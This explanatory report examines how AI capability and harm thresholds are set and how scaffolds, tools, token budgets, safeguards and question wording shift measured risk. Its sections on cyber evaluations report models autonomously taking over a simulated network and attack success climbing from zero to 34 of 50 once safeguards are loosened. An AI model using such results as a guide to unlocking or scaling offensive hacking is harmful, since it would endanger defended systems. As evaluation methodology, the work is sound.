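# Attributing AI capability and harm thresholds when other factors also move measured risk

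## What a threshold is, and what else moves the measured risk

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems publish rules for deciding when a system is too dangerous to release, or even to keep developing, without extra protection. These rules use thresholds, which are levels set in advance at which the developer has to act. Governments have begun to write thresholds into law as well.

Crossing a threshold can disrupt a developer's work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, a notice of 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was then testing, had reached the highest cybersecurity level in its rules. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. After more tests, OpenAI concluded that the model did reach that level (*Path to Astra*, 1 September 2026).

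Threshold decisions rest largely on test results, which depend partly on the software around the model, the tools, the time budget and the target. Testers choose all of these, and a different choice can put the same model on the other side of the threshold. Attribution means working out how much of a result, or of a later harm, comes from the model and how much from other factors.

### Three kinds of threshold

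A capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI system at which a developer or regulator must act. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system is "Critical" in cybersecurity if a "tool-augmented model" can, with no human help, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems in real use. (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about; a hardened system is a well-protected one.) A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At "High", the level below, OpenAI can continue development under security controls but needs safeguards against misuse before release. This wording still applied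 in late October 2026, when OpenAI put another model in the Critical class, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

A harm threshold is a stated level of expected or observed damage that a system must not exceed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy Californian and European law, covers the risk that a model materially contributes to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" in one incident. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" at a much higher level, thousands of people dead or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures only define which harms count,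 so OpenAI still has to judge how likely those harms are and whether it can accept the remaining risk.

Risk thresholds combine severity with probability, and other industries have them. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite the American aviation rule that a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. They found no AI company that appeared to have such a limit.

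Compute thresholds use the amount of computation that went into training a model as a proxy for its risk. The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic). A developer can forecast that number before training starts, which nobody can do reliably for risk. But computation only roughly predicts ability, which in turn only roughly predicts risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

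They also describe how the other two kinds should fit together. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then traces the paths from a model's abilities to the harm, and places the capability threshold where the risk would exceed that limit. That placement depends on assumptions about how many people want to do damage, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. If these conditions change, the threshold is in the wrong place even though no model has changed.

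Some thresholds include conditions of use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table headed "Capability or usage threshold". One entry covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and that have moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access to sensitive assets.

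### Model, scaffold and world

A language model produces text, so it can't take a hacking test without software that passes the text to a computer, runs the commands and returns the results. This software is called the scaffold, or harness, and it often plans the steps too. A model together with its scaffold and tools is an agent system, and a cyber evaluation measures an agent system in a particular setting.

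*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, divides performance into contributions from the model, the scaffold and the world. It examines claims that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics. Much of the credit may belong to splitting a problem into subgoals and to Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The researchers audited public reports of such successes and found that the reports lacked information needed to separate the model's contribution from those of the scaffold and the world. Whether a tool such as Lean belongs to the scaffold or the world seems partly a matter of convention, and recording its use matters more than how it is classified.

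Perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, comes close to measuring the bare model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed it, alongside other evaluations, as the basis for industry-wide capability limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A perplexity limit would avoid the scaffold problem by leaving out much of what the scaffold and the extra reasoning make possible.

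Computation at run time is one of the better documented factors besides the model itself that move measured risk. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported. The budget was 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving when the budget ran out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and its performance had not levelled off either, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both scores depend on the token budget as well as the model, so an attacker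 with a larger budget might do better.

The same test shows that the target matters. AISI's network had no active defenders or security monitoring, and the institute said it could not tell from the results whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system. OpenAI's Critical threshold is about hardened systems, so a high score on the undefended network is only some evidence about whether a model meets that threshold.

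Measured risk also depends on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can through prompting, scaffolding, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured performance and what better elicitation would achieve. OpenAI tries to close this gap by testing with the best scaffolds available and with a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, but it still treats the result as a lower bound.

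Risk also depends on who is using the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compares the path to a harmful result to a ladder. A novice, a trained expert and a state weapons programme each start with some rungs in place (money, materials, skill, access), and AI supplies some of the missing ones. The same model can therefore bring one user within reach of a harmful result while another is still far from it.

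Safeguards can outweigh all of these factors. Anthropic ran one model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each, and changed only the safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the access tiers used in the test. Ordinary customers get a model that blocks most cyber work, and vetted security professionals get fewer blocks. With the ordinary safeguards, all 50 attempts ended at the first prompt. The tier for defensive work allowed 4 successes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reported that the tier for authorised attack-testing produced no blocks and 34 successes. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives the success rate without safeguards as 67.6 percent, nearly the same as 34 in 50. The measured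 success rate ranged from 0 to 68 percent, although the model's underlying ability was constant.

### One tool, several roles

People often call every one of these influences a confounder. That is too loose, and it leads to wrong corrections. A small invented example shows why. Suppose a tester gives an old and a new model the same hacking test, with and without a code-execution tool, which lets a model run the programs it writes and read their output. Each combination gets 50 attempts, and these are the passes:

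| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0 | 5 |
| New model | 0 | 30 |

The new model passes only when it has the tool. Is that the model's doing or the tool's?

The full table shows an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Swapping the old model for the new one adds nothing without the tool and 25 passes with it. Relative to the old model without the tool, the tool alone adds 5 passes, the new model alone adds none, and the other 25 appear only when both are present. Any rule for dividing those 25 between model and tool is a convention. The security firm XBOW found something similar when it compared Mythos Preview with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model missed 42 percent fewer vulnerabilities, and 55 percent fewer with source code to read, according to The Decoder's report *New Claude Mythos becomes the first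 AI model to clear all cyberattack*. If both models had the code in the second comparison, the size of the newer model's advantage depended on access to it.

Now suppose that nobody ran the experiment, and an analyst has only records from security firms that chose their own equipment. Firms that already had a code-execution environment bought the new model because it works well there, and the others kept the old one. Tool access is now a confounder because it influences both the factor under study (which model a firm uses) and the outcome (whether the attack succeeds). The raw comparison is 30 passes against 0, a difference of 30, but the new model adds only 25 passes with the tool and 0 without it. The analyst should compare firms that have the same tool access but use different models. If the sorting was complete, there are no such firms, and the analyst cannot determine the new model's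 effect from these records.

In a variant of this example, the maker ships the new model with the tool switched on, whereas the old model came without it. Buying the new model now gives a firm the tool, and the tool makes the passes possible. Tool access is then a mediator, a variable through which the factor under study produces its effect. An analyst who wants to know what happens when firms upgrade needs the full 30, and holding tool access constant would remove part of that effect. The records look identical in both cases, so the analyst has to know how the firms got the tool to decide whether to adjust for it.

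A tester may also not be comparing anything, and may just want to know what an attacker with an ordinary computer could do with the new model. Such an attacker can run code, so a test without the tool records 0 when the right figure is about 30. This is measurement error, a gap between the recorded value and the true value of what the tester wants to measure. If the tester had asked about a product that cannot run code, 0 would have been correct. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy versions, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as having the model write out its reasoning, or sampling several answers and keeping the best. It thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

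And sometimes the tool is simply part of the definition. OpenAI's Critical threshold names a "tool-augmented model", so the relevant figure is the one with the tool, and how much the tool contributed has no bearing on whether the model has crossed. (OpenAI has not been entirely consistent here. Its August notice on Astra restated the threshold without those words, and its September announcement brought them back as "the right tools and access".)

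This distinction matters for Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which is met if, among other things, progress in AI doubles in speed and the doubling is plausibly "substantially attributable to the automation of research" or engineering, rather than to extra staff or computing power. Computing power could be a confounder, because new chips speed up progress directly and also let a company run more automated researchers. It could also be a mediator if AI agents design better data centres that give the company more computing power. Subtracting computing power's contribution would be right in the first case but would understate the effect of automation in the second.

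### What the model adds, what the system can do, what harm follows

Three questions tend to run together in discussions of thresholds, and they need different evidence.

Uplift is the change in what people achieve with AI access compared with what they achieve without it. Within a single study, the comparison group is the control condition, such as people who have only internet search. A baseline is the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. For example, OpenAI judges a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. The choice of baseline matters because the same model can look like a large advance over 2021 tools but a very small one over a rival model released last month.

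An evaluator can measure what the whole system can do without comparing it to anything else. AISI's result of 3 takeovers in 10 attempts is this kind of measurement, and so is a finding that Astra meets the Critical description. Neither result shows how much better the model is than what attackers already have.

The harm a system causes in use depends on who has it, what they want and who is defending against them. Koessler and colleagues noticed that developers setting capability thresholds mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and pay less attention to how likely that is. Such a threshold can be too strict if attackers cannot get the model or defences have improved.

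Anthropic's safeguards test illustrates the difference between a system's measured capability, what the model adds, and the expected harm. The 34 successes in 50 measure how one system, with one set of safeguards, performed on one set of challenges. They do not show what Opus 5.5 adds, because Anthropic's comparison had no second model and no group of human testers working without AI. They also do not predict harm. The tier with the 34 successes is open only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted, and those organisations may use it to find and fix vulnerabilities before an attacker finds them. Giving them the less restricted model raises the measured capability but could well lower the expected damage.

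## What must be assumed before a crossing can be credited to one factor

Saying that a new model caused a crossing means comparing what happened with what would have happened with the old one. Let Y(m, s) be the potential outcome of an attempt at a task with model m and scaffold s, equal to 1 if the attempt would succeed and 0 if it would fail. Each attempt has a potential outcome for every combination of model and scaffold, but the tester observes only one of them, so the tester averages over many attempts. The effect of the new model is the average of Y(new, s) minus the average of Y(old, s), with the same scaffold, tasks, token budget and safeguards in both cases.

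That difference is the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate. It depends on the scaffold, s, so "the effect of the new model" is undefined until someone specifies the scaffold.

### Three assumptions

*Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends defining the estimand before asking which assumptions would link it to the data. It names three: exchangeability, consistency and positivity.

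Exchangeability means that the groups being compared would have had the same results, on average, under the same treatment. A tester can get close to this by giving both models the same tasks. Records of ordinary use do not guarantee it. The security firms, for example, bought the new model because they already had the tool it needed. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) addresses this problem for language-model services. A scoring rule fitted only to logged outcomes is biased by how people chose their models, so the paper proposes running each model again on the same inputs and scoring the new outputs with a rule learned from a separate experiment. The logs are then used only to make the estimate more precise.

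Consistency requires the factor to be one well-defined thing. "A rich scaffold" could mean any of a dozen programs with different effects. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared the same models on the same questions with and without scaffolds. It claims only to have measured each scaffold as built, and it could not separate a scaffold's architecture from the prompts inside it.

A ten-point rise in a benchmark score may mean different things for real attacks, depending on whether the developer trained a bigger model, fine-tuned it on similar questions or let it reason for longer. *Longitudinal causal effect of modified creatinine index on all-cause mortality*, a study of kidney patients, warns of the same problem with an index that a patient could raise through diet, exercise or treatment for inflammation, each perhaps with a different effect on survival.

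Positivity requires every combination under comparison to have some chance of occurring. *The Role of Ambient Ozone in Epidemiologic Studies of Heat-Related Mortality* gives the example of a data set with no cool, high-ozone days, which cannot show what heat does on high-ozone days. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that are missing by chance from those that cannot exist. AI testers can often fill in a combination that is missing by chance by running the old model in the new scaffold. If the combination is impossible (a text-only model cannot use a tool that returns images), the analyst can only drop those cases, which changes the estimand to the effect among the cases that remain.

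The data can partly reveal a failure of positivity, but *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* cautions that statistical tests usually cannot show whether identifying assumptions hold, so the analyst has to argue for them from theory and other evidence.

### The capability at which success reaches the line

Suppose a developer must act once the success rate on some attack reaches p∗. Let C be a model's capability score, and let T be 1 if the model has tools and 0 if it does not. A simple model of success is

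logit P(success) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>C + b<sub>2</sub>T

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1 − p)). It stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line, so a straight line in C never predicts an impossible probability. Setting the left side to logit p∗ and solving for C gives the capability threshold:

C∗ = (logit p∗ − b<sub>0</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>T) / b<sub>1</sub>

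If b<sub>0</sub> = −4, b<sub>1</sub> = 0.1, b<sub>2</sub> = 1.5 and p∗ = 0.5, the logit of p∗ is zero, so the capability threshold is 4/0.1 = 40 without tools and (4 − 1.5)/0.1 = 25 with tools. Tools lower the threshold by b<sub>2</sub>/b<sub>1</sub> = 15 points. A stricter developer who acts at a 20 percent success rate gets thresholds of about 26 and 11, which are also 15 points apart. The capability threshold therefore differs for each setting of T.

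Now suppose that every model scoring above 30 has tools and no model below 30 does. The success rate jumps from 27 percent just below 30 to 62 percent just above it, so an analyst who ignores tools would put the 50 percent threshold at about 30. (If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 60, an ordinary logistic curve fitted to all the results crosses 50 percent between 31 and 32.) That threshold is wrong both with and without tools. A model scoring 28 with tools would already succeed more than half the time, while a model scoring 35 without tools would succeed only 38 percent of the time.

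In this example, adding T to the regression recovers the thresholds of 40 without tools and 25 with them, but only because the data came from a straight line. The data include no tool-free model near 40 and no tool-using model near 25, so both thresholds are extrapolations. An account in which tools have no effect and the ability to carry out attacks jumps at a score of 30 fits the same data equally well. Testing a few models that score about 25 with tools, and a few that score about 40 without them, would help decide between the two accounts.

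The formula also assumes that tools add the same 1.5 to the log-odds for every model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a test of the opposite prediction, that a scaffold works better with some models than with others. If stronger models make better use of tools, the equation needs another term, b<sub>3</sub>CT, and the threshold with tools becomes (logit p∗ − b<sub>0</sub> − b<sub>2</sub>)/(b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>3</sub>). With b<sub>3</sub> = 0.05, this threshold is about 17, while the threshold without tools stays at 40.

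Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. In the original equation, without the extra term, tools raise a model scoring 10 from 5 to 18 percent and a model scoring 40 from 50 to 82 percent. The stronger model gains more than twice as much in percentage points, but both gain the same amount in log-odds. *A proposal for capturing interaction and effect modification using DAGs* notes that interaction is always relative to a chosen scale. Anyone who claims that tools help strong models more therefore has to say which scale they are using.

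### Why an interaction leaves no unique share

Suppose the tester has run all four combinations of two models and two scaffolds, on the same tasks, often enough to ignore sampling error. These are invented success rates:

| | Plain scaffold | Rich scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 30% |
| New model | 35% | 65% |

Success rises by 45 percentage points from the old model in the plain scaffold to the new model in the rich one. Changing the model first adds 15 points, and then changing the scaffold adds 30. Changing the scaffold first adds 10 points, and then changing the model adds 35. The model's share is therefore 15 or 35 points depending on the order, even though all three assumptions hold, and better data would not settle which is right.

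Both accounts add up to 45. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on banking forecasts, shows that every order of change gives an exact breakdown of the total. The fact that a breakdown adds up is therefore no evidence for the order used.

The disagreement comes from the interaction. The two separate effects, 15 and 10 points, would together raise success from 20 to 45 percent. The observed rate is 65 percent, and the extra 20 points appear only when both changes are present.

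The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a coalition's winnings, is a well-known way to divide such a total. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of adding the factors. The model gets (15 + 35)/2 = 25 and the scaffold gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20. Jansma (2026), in *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling*, shows that two methods from climate science are equivalent to the Shapley value. One averages over orders, and the other splits each interaction equally among the factors that produce it. In the table, the second method also gives the model 15 + 10 = 25 and the scaffold 10 + 10 = 20.

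The Shapley value is the only way of dividing credit that meets four requirements. The shares must add up to the total. A factor that never changes the result must get nothing. Two factors that always make the same difference must get the same share. If the outcome is a sum of two outcomes, the shares must add in the same way. These requirements are reasonable, but the four success rates don't require the equal split of the 20 points, which comes from the third requirement.

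Thresholds make interactions more common. Jansma's worked example measures how far, and for how long, warming exceeds 2°C by 2100 in a high-emissions scenario. It uses a simple climate model with 14 influences that can each be on or off, so covering every combination takes 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 runs. All 14 together produce 141.3 degree-years above 2°C. Switched on one at a time, they produce a total of 108.9, so 23 percent of the result cannot be credited to any single influence. A threshold can create such a gap even when the temperatures add. Two influences that each warm the planet by 1.5 degrees cause no excess over 2 degrees alone, but one degree of excess together.

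A yes-or-no threshold has the same effect on the table of success rates:

- If the line is at 50 percent, only the new model in the rich scaffold crosses it. Neither change is enough alone, and the Shapley value gives the model half the credit for the crossing.
- With the line at 33 percent, the new model crosses in either scaffold and the old one in neither, so the model gets all the credit whatever the order.
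- At 25 percent either change is enough, and the model is back to half.

The success rates are the same in all three cases. Moving the line is enough to change who gets the credit.

Critics of the Shapley value object to how it handles interactions. *Shapley Sets* (2023) uses the function X<sub>1</sub> + 2X<sub>2</sub>X<sub>3</sub>, where each input averages zero, and explains the case where all three equal 1. The Shapley value gives the three inputs equal credit, although a change in X<sub>2</sub> or X<sub>3</sub> would move the output twice as much as the same change in X<sub>1</sub>. The paper's alternative gives X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> a joint share. In the table, the model and the scaffold interact, so this method would give them a joint share of 45. It seems more useful to report 15 for the model alone, 10 for the scaffold alone and 20 for the interaction. A reader can use those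 three numbers to work out the credit for adding the factors in either order, or the Shapley values, but can't recover them from the joint 45 or from the Shapley values of 25 and 20. Epidemiologists have a similar custom, and *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* describes a layout that shows the separate and joint effects of two exposures side by side.

Causal knowledge can sometimes determine the order. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes a method that changes causes before the things they influence. If the new model's arrival led the company to build the rich scaffold, the model is changed first and credited with 15 points, leaving 30 for the scaffold. This requires far fewer estimates than the Shapley value, but it leaves out how the model's effect would differ if the scaffold had changed first.

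For a decision about release, the order matters less because the decision determines what to hold fixed. Releasing the new model adds 35 points if all attackers already have the rich scaffold and 15 if none do. If a fraction q have it, and having it is unrelated to how hard their targets are, the average increase is 15 + 20q, so the Shapley answer of 25 is correct only when exactly half of them have it. For a company deciding whether to publish the scaffold, publishing adds 10 points before the new model is out and 30 points after.

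### Blame after the event

After an attack has succeeded with the new model and the rich scaffold, an investigator instead wants to know how far the model was responsible. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) warns that looking forward from causes and looking back from an outcome can lead to contrasting conclusions.

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, work through the backward question for lung cancer, with smoking and asbestos as the two risk factors. In their data, the risk is 0.12 percent for people with neither exposure, 0.95 percent for those who only smoked, 0.67 percent for those exposed only to asbestos and 4.51 percent for those with both. A worker who had both exposures and got cancer may have needed both to get it, or only smoking, or only asbestos,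 or either one, or he may have gotten it even with neither. These are five patterns of potential outcomes, and nobody can observe which one is his.

Luo and colleagues assume that there is no confounding, that neither exposure causes the other and that neither ever protects anyone. They also need a rule for dividing responsibility under each possible pattern of causes. Their simplest rule assigns all the responsibility to a sole active cause and splits it equally when both exposures matter. On average across the possible patterns, this rule assigns 51.8 percent of the responsibility to smoking, 45.6 percent to asbestos and 2.7 percent to the worker's background risk.

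A lawyer might instead ask, for each exposure separately, how likely the worker would have been to avoid the disease without it. On the same figures and assumptions, the answers are about 85 percent for smoking and 79 percent for asbestos. They add up to 164 percent because a worker who became ill only because of the combination would have avoided the disease if either exposure had been absent, and so counts toward both figures.

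The choice of rule matters more than the statistical uncertainty. A rule that is harsher on the employer assigns 56 to 57 percent to asbestos and 40 to 41 percent to smoking. One that is harsher on smoking assigns it 61 to 62 percent, and one that reserves more for background risk assigns it 33 percent. Smoking's share therefore varies by almost 30 points between rules, while the range of possible answers for this worker under any one rule is never wider than about one point.

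The simplest rule also applies to the invented success rates. Of the 65 percent of attacks that succeed with the new model and rich scaffold, 25/65 or 38 percent are attributed to the model and 20/65 or 31 percent to the scaffold. The remaining 31 percent would have succeeded with the old model and plain scaffold. The numerators 25 and 20 are again the Shapley values. But the rule assumes that neither factor ever prevents an attack from succeeding, which is harder to defend for AI than for asbestos. A newer model may refuse a request that the old one would have carried out, and then these formulas no longer hold.

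Luo and colleagues also describe a legal rule of thumb that links a harm to a source only if the source more than doubled the risk. With the rich scaffold in place, the new model multiplies the success rate by 65/30, or 2.2. With the new model in place, the rich scaffold multiplies it by 65/35, or 1.9. The rule would link the harm to the model but not to the scaffold, although removing either would cut the success rate by a similar amount, 35 points for the model and 30 for the scaffold. Courts don't always follow the rule. In a 2011 asbestos case, the UK Supreme Court held the employer fully responsible even though the workplace exposure had multiplied the risk by only about 1.18.

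### What a capability score has to mean

The threshold formula takes C for granted. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score is evidence of capability only under a stated theory of what capability is. They say that most AI benchmarks rely on the simplest theory without admitting it. This is classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century and treats a score φ as true ability θ plus random error ε:

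φ = θ + ε

The error averages zero and is unrelated to ability, so averaging over enough comparable questions gives a result close to θ.

Language models break this assumption, because small changes in the test can shift their scores systematically. Jo and Wilson write the score on question i as

φ<sub>i</sub> = θ<sub>i</sub> + s(x<sub>i</sub>) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε<sub>i</sub>

Here s is the effect of the wording x<sub>i</sub>, r is the effect of settings such as the randomness in the model's word choice, and g is the effect of context, such as standing instructions from the developer. Wording alone is enough to make ability uncertain. Suppose a model gets a question right 60 percent of the time. Its ability θ on that question could be 60 with a neutral wording, 70 with a wording that lowers its score by 10 points, or 50 with a wording that raises it by 10. Repeating the question a thousand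 times gives a very precise estimate of θ + s but no information about how to divide the sum, which in statistical terms means that θ is not identified.

To recover θ, Jo and Wilson assume that s averages zero over a question's "natural perturbations", roughly the different ways people might ask it. If so, a tester could sample many phrasings at random and average the results. Testers can seldom do this with benchmarks, because each question usually has one phrasing and the same team or software wrote them all, so the shifts can go in the same direction and fail to cancel. Rewriting every question several times helps if the rewrites are closer to natural phrasing than the originals were, but any bias the rewrites share will remain, however many there are.

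Jo and Wilson measured how wording shifts scores on eight short language tasks, using seven small open models and 20 variants of each question. Scores on the original wording differed from the average over the variants by as much as 15 points. On a rhyming task, the original wording gave one Llama model a score below its average, but gave a Qwen and a Gemma model scores above theirs. On a task about causal judgement, averaging over the variants reversed the ranking of two pairs of models. Giving two models identical questions therefore doesn't remove the effect of wording from the comparison, since the same wording can help one and hurt the other.

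The gaps were mostly smaller for GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, up to about 8 points on one task and somewhat more on a set of graduate-level science questions. All these models are far behind the current frontier, and the shifts may be smaller in newer ones. The identification problem exists whatever the size of the shift, but it matters for a threshold decision only when a score is close enough to the threshold for the shift to move it across.

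A different theory also gives a different C. Item response theory, which many adaptive school tests use, gives each question its own difficulty and makes the log-odds of a correct answer a linear function of ability, just as the threshold formula does. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two tasks, but its estimated ability under this theory was lower on the task with easier questions. A third family of theories breaks capability down into skills. In one version a question requires all of its listed skills, and in another any one of them is enough. An attack in which every step must work resembles the first version, so a good average across the skills could hide a missing one. Researchers can also extract common factors from the scores of many models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) does this, but says the results give no rigorous basis for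 claiming that the capabilities cause the scores.

Jo and Wilson discuss two objections. The first is that benchmarks are engineering tools, which only need to be simple and to point developers in the right direction. They reply that even a rough tool requires choosing which variation to treat as noise, and that people go on to use the scores to support much bigger claims. The second is that an evaluation should predict real events, such as safety incidents, and that hidden abilities are irrelevant. Jo and Wilson accept real events as the final test but think an explicit theory helps people see what a score predicts.

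The second objection is partly right for dangerous capabilities. If a tester can run the attack in a realistic setting, the attack's success rate is enough, and θ adds little. But often nobody can run the attack safely, so testers have to rely on a score from a substitute test. Predicting the attack's success from that score requires a theory of what the test and the attack have in common.

### Average or best achievable performance

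Jo and Wilson's assumption that the effects of wording average zero also defines capability as average performance over natural phrasings. In their experiments, they kept the model's settings constant and did not allow extended reasoning or picking the best of several answers. Measuring capability this way is sensible for a developer who wants to know how well a product will work for ordinary customers.

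An attacker tries several phrasings, scaffolds and settings and keeps the ones that work, rather than choosing at random. Suppose five ways of running a model succeed in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90 percent of attempts. The average success rate is 38 percent and the best is 90 percent. Both are valid measures, but the model crosses a 50 percent threshold only if the best rate is used. OpenAI tests with the best available scaffolds, which suggests using the best rate, though its definition of Critical doesn't specify a success rate.

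Estimating an average takes different evidence from estimating a maximum. A tester can estimate an average from a random sample of phrasings, and the estimate improves as the sample grows. A maximum depends on which methods count, so its definition has to include a limit on the attacker's money, time and skill. Even then, a search that misses the best method underestimates the maximum, which is why testers treat their result as a lower bound. The estimate can also be too high. If a tester tries a hundred methods a few times each and reports the highest score, that score will partly reflect luck, so the tester needs to run the winning method again on a fresh set of attempts.

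The credit assigned to the model also depends on the estimand. A comparison of best achievable performance gives each model the scaffold that suits it best. In the two-by-two table, the rich scaffold is best for both models, so the new model's contribution is 65 − 30 = 35 points. If the estimand is performance in ordinary use and the plain scaffold is the usual one, the contribution is 15 points. If the two models did best in different scaffolds, the best-case comparison would change both the model and the scaffold, so it would no longer isolate the model's effect. A developer could still learn from it how much further a determined attacker could get after the release.

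## Experiments that vary the scaffold and the tools

The most direct way to separate a model's contribution from its scaffold's is to test every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Statisticians call this a crossed, or factorial, design. The tester decides which model goes with which scaffold, so buying habits can't distort the comparison, and every combination occurs unless runs fail. The design is expensive because the number of runs is the number of models times the number of scaffolds, tasks and attempts. Several researchers have run such experiments, though not all the experiments covered every combination.

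### A model with a term for each task

An analyst could simply compare the average success rates of the combinations. A mixed-effects logistic model also uses the fact that the same tasks come up in all of them. For an attempt at task i by model m in scaffold s, it has the form

logit P(success) = μ + α<sub>m</sub> + β<sub>s</sub> + γ<sub>ms</sub> + u<sub>i</sub>

The analyst picks one model and one scaffold as references, and μ is their log-odds of success on a task of average difficulty. α<sub>m</sub> is the difference in log-odds between model m and the reference model in the reference scaffold, and β<sub>s</sub> is the change in the reference model's log-odds when it uses scaffold s instead. The interaction, γ<sub>ms</sub>, is the effect of scaffold s on model m beyond its effect on the reference model. If every γ is zero, a scaffold adds the same amount to every model's log-odds.

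The last term, u<sub>i</sub>, accounts for some tasks being easier than others. It is a random effect, so the analyst treats the tasks' difficulties as draws from a normal distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution. The other terms are fixed effects, which are separate numbers for the particular models and scaffolds in the experiment. A mixed model has both kinds of effect. Without u<sub>i</sub>, the analyst would be treating 45 attempts at one very easy question as 45 independent pieces of evidence.

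The analyst uses a likelihood-ratio test to find out whether scaffolds affect models differently, comparing how well the equation fits with and without the γ terms.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, treat models and scaffolds as random effects too. Their equation estimates how much results would vary with another scaffold from the same population, whereas fixed effects describe only the scaffolds in the experiment. Threshold decisions often need the broader estimate because attackers will use scaffolds that nobody tested. But an estimate of this variation based on two or three scaffolds is very imprecise, and few experiments include more.

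Hardy and colleagues also added terms for how well a task suits a given model or scaffold. They fitted this version to nine agent benchmarks and estimated an 84 percent probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score, so a tester who looks only at averages would miss a change on a task that matters for a threshold.

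### Five models in three scaffolds

GAIA is a benchmark that tests general assistants on questions requiring web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the next. Each model was to attempt each question three times in each scaffold, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards, but departed from the plan by switching off extended reasoning for all the models to save money.

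The scaffolds differ in how they organise the work:

- ReAct, the most common design, alternates between reasoning and using a tool.
- In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plays three roles. It plans the next steps, carries them out, and then judges the answer and can ask for another round.
- The planner-then-executor scaffold has the model write a complete plan without tools, and a fresh prompt then carries the plan out.

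These are the success rates on the harder questions, leaving out runs that a software fault interrupted:

| | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

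Changing the scaffold moved Opus's score by 28 percentage points, the largest gap in the experiment. Opus scored 21 points below GPT-5.5 in ReAct and 6 points above it in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. If GAIA measured a dangerous ability and the threshold were 80 percent, no model would cross it in ReAct, only Opus would cross it in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, and Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5 would all cross it in the third scaffold.

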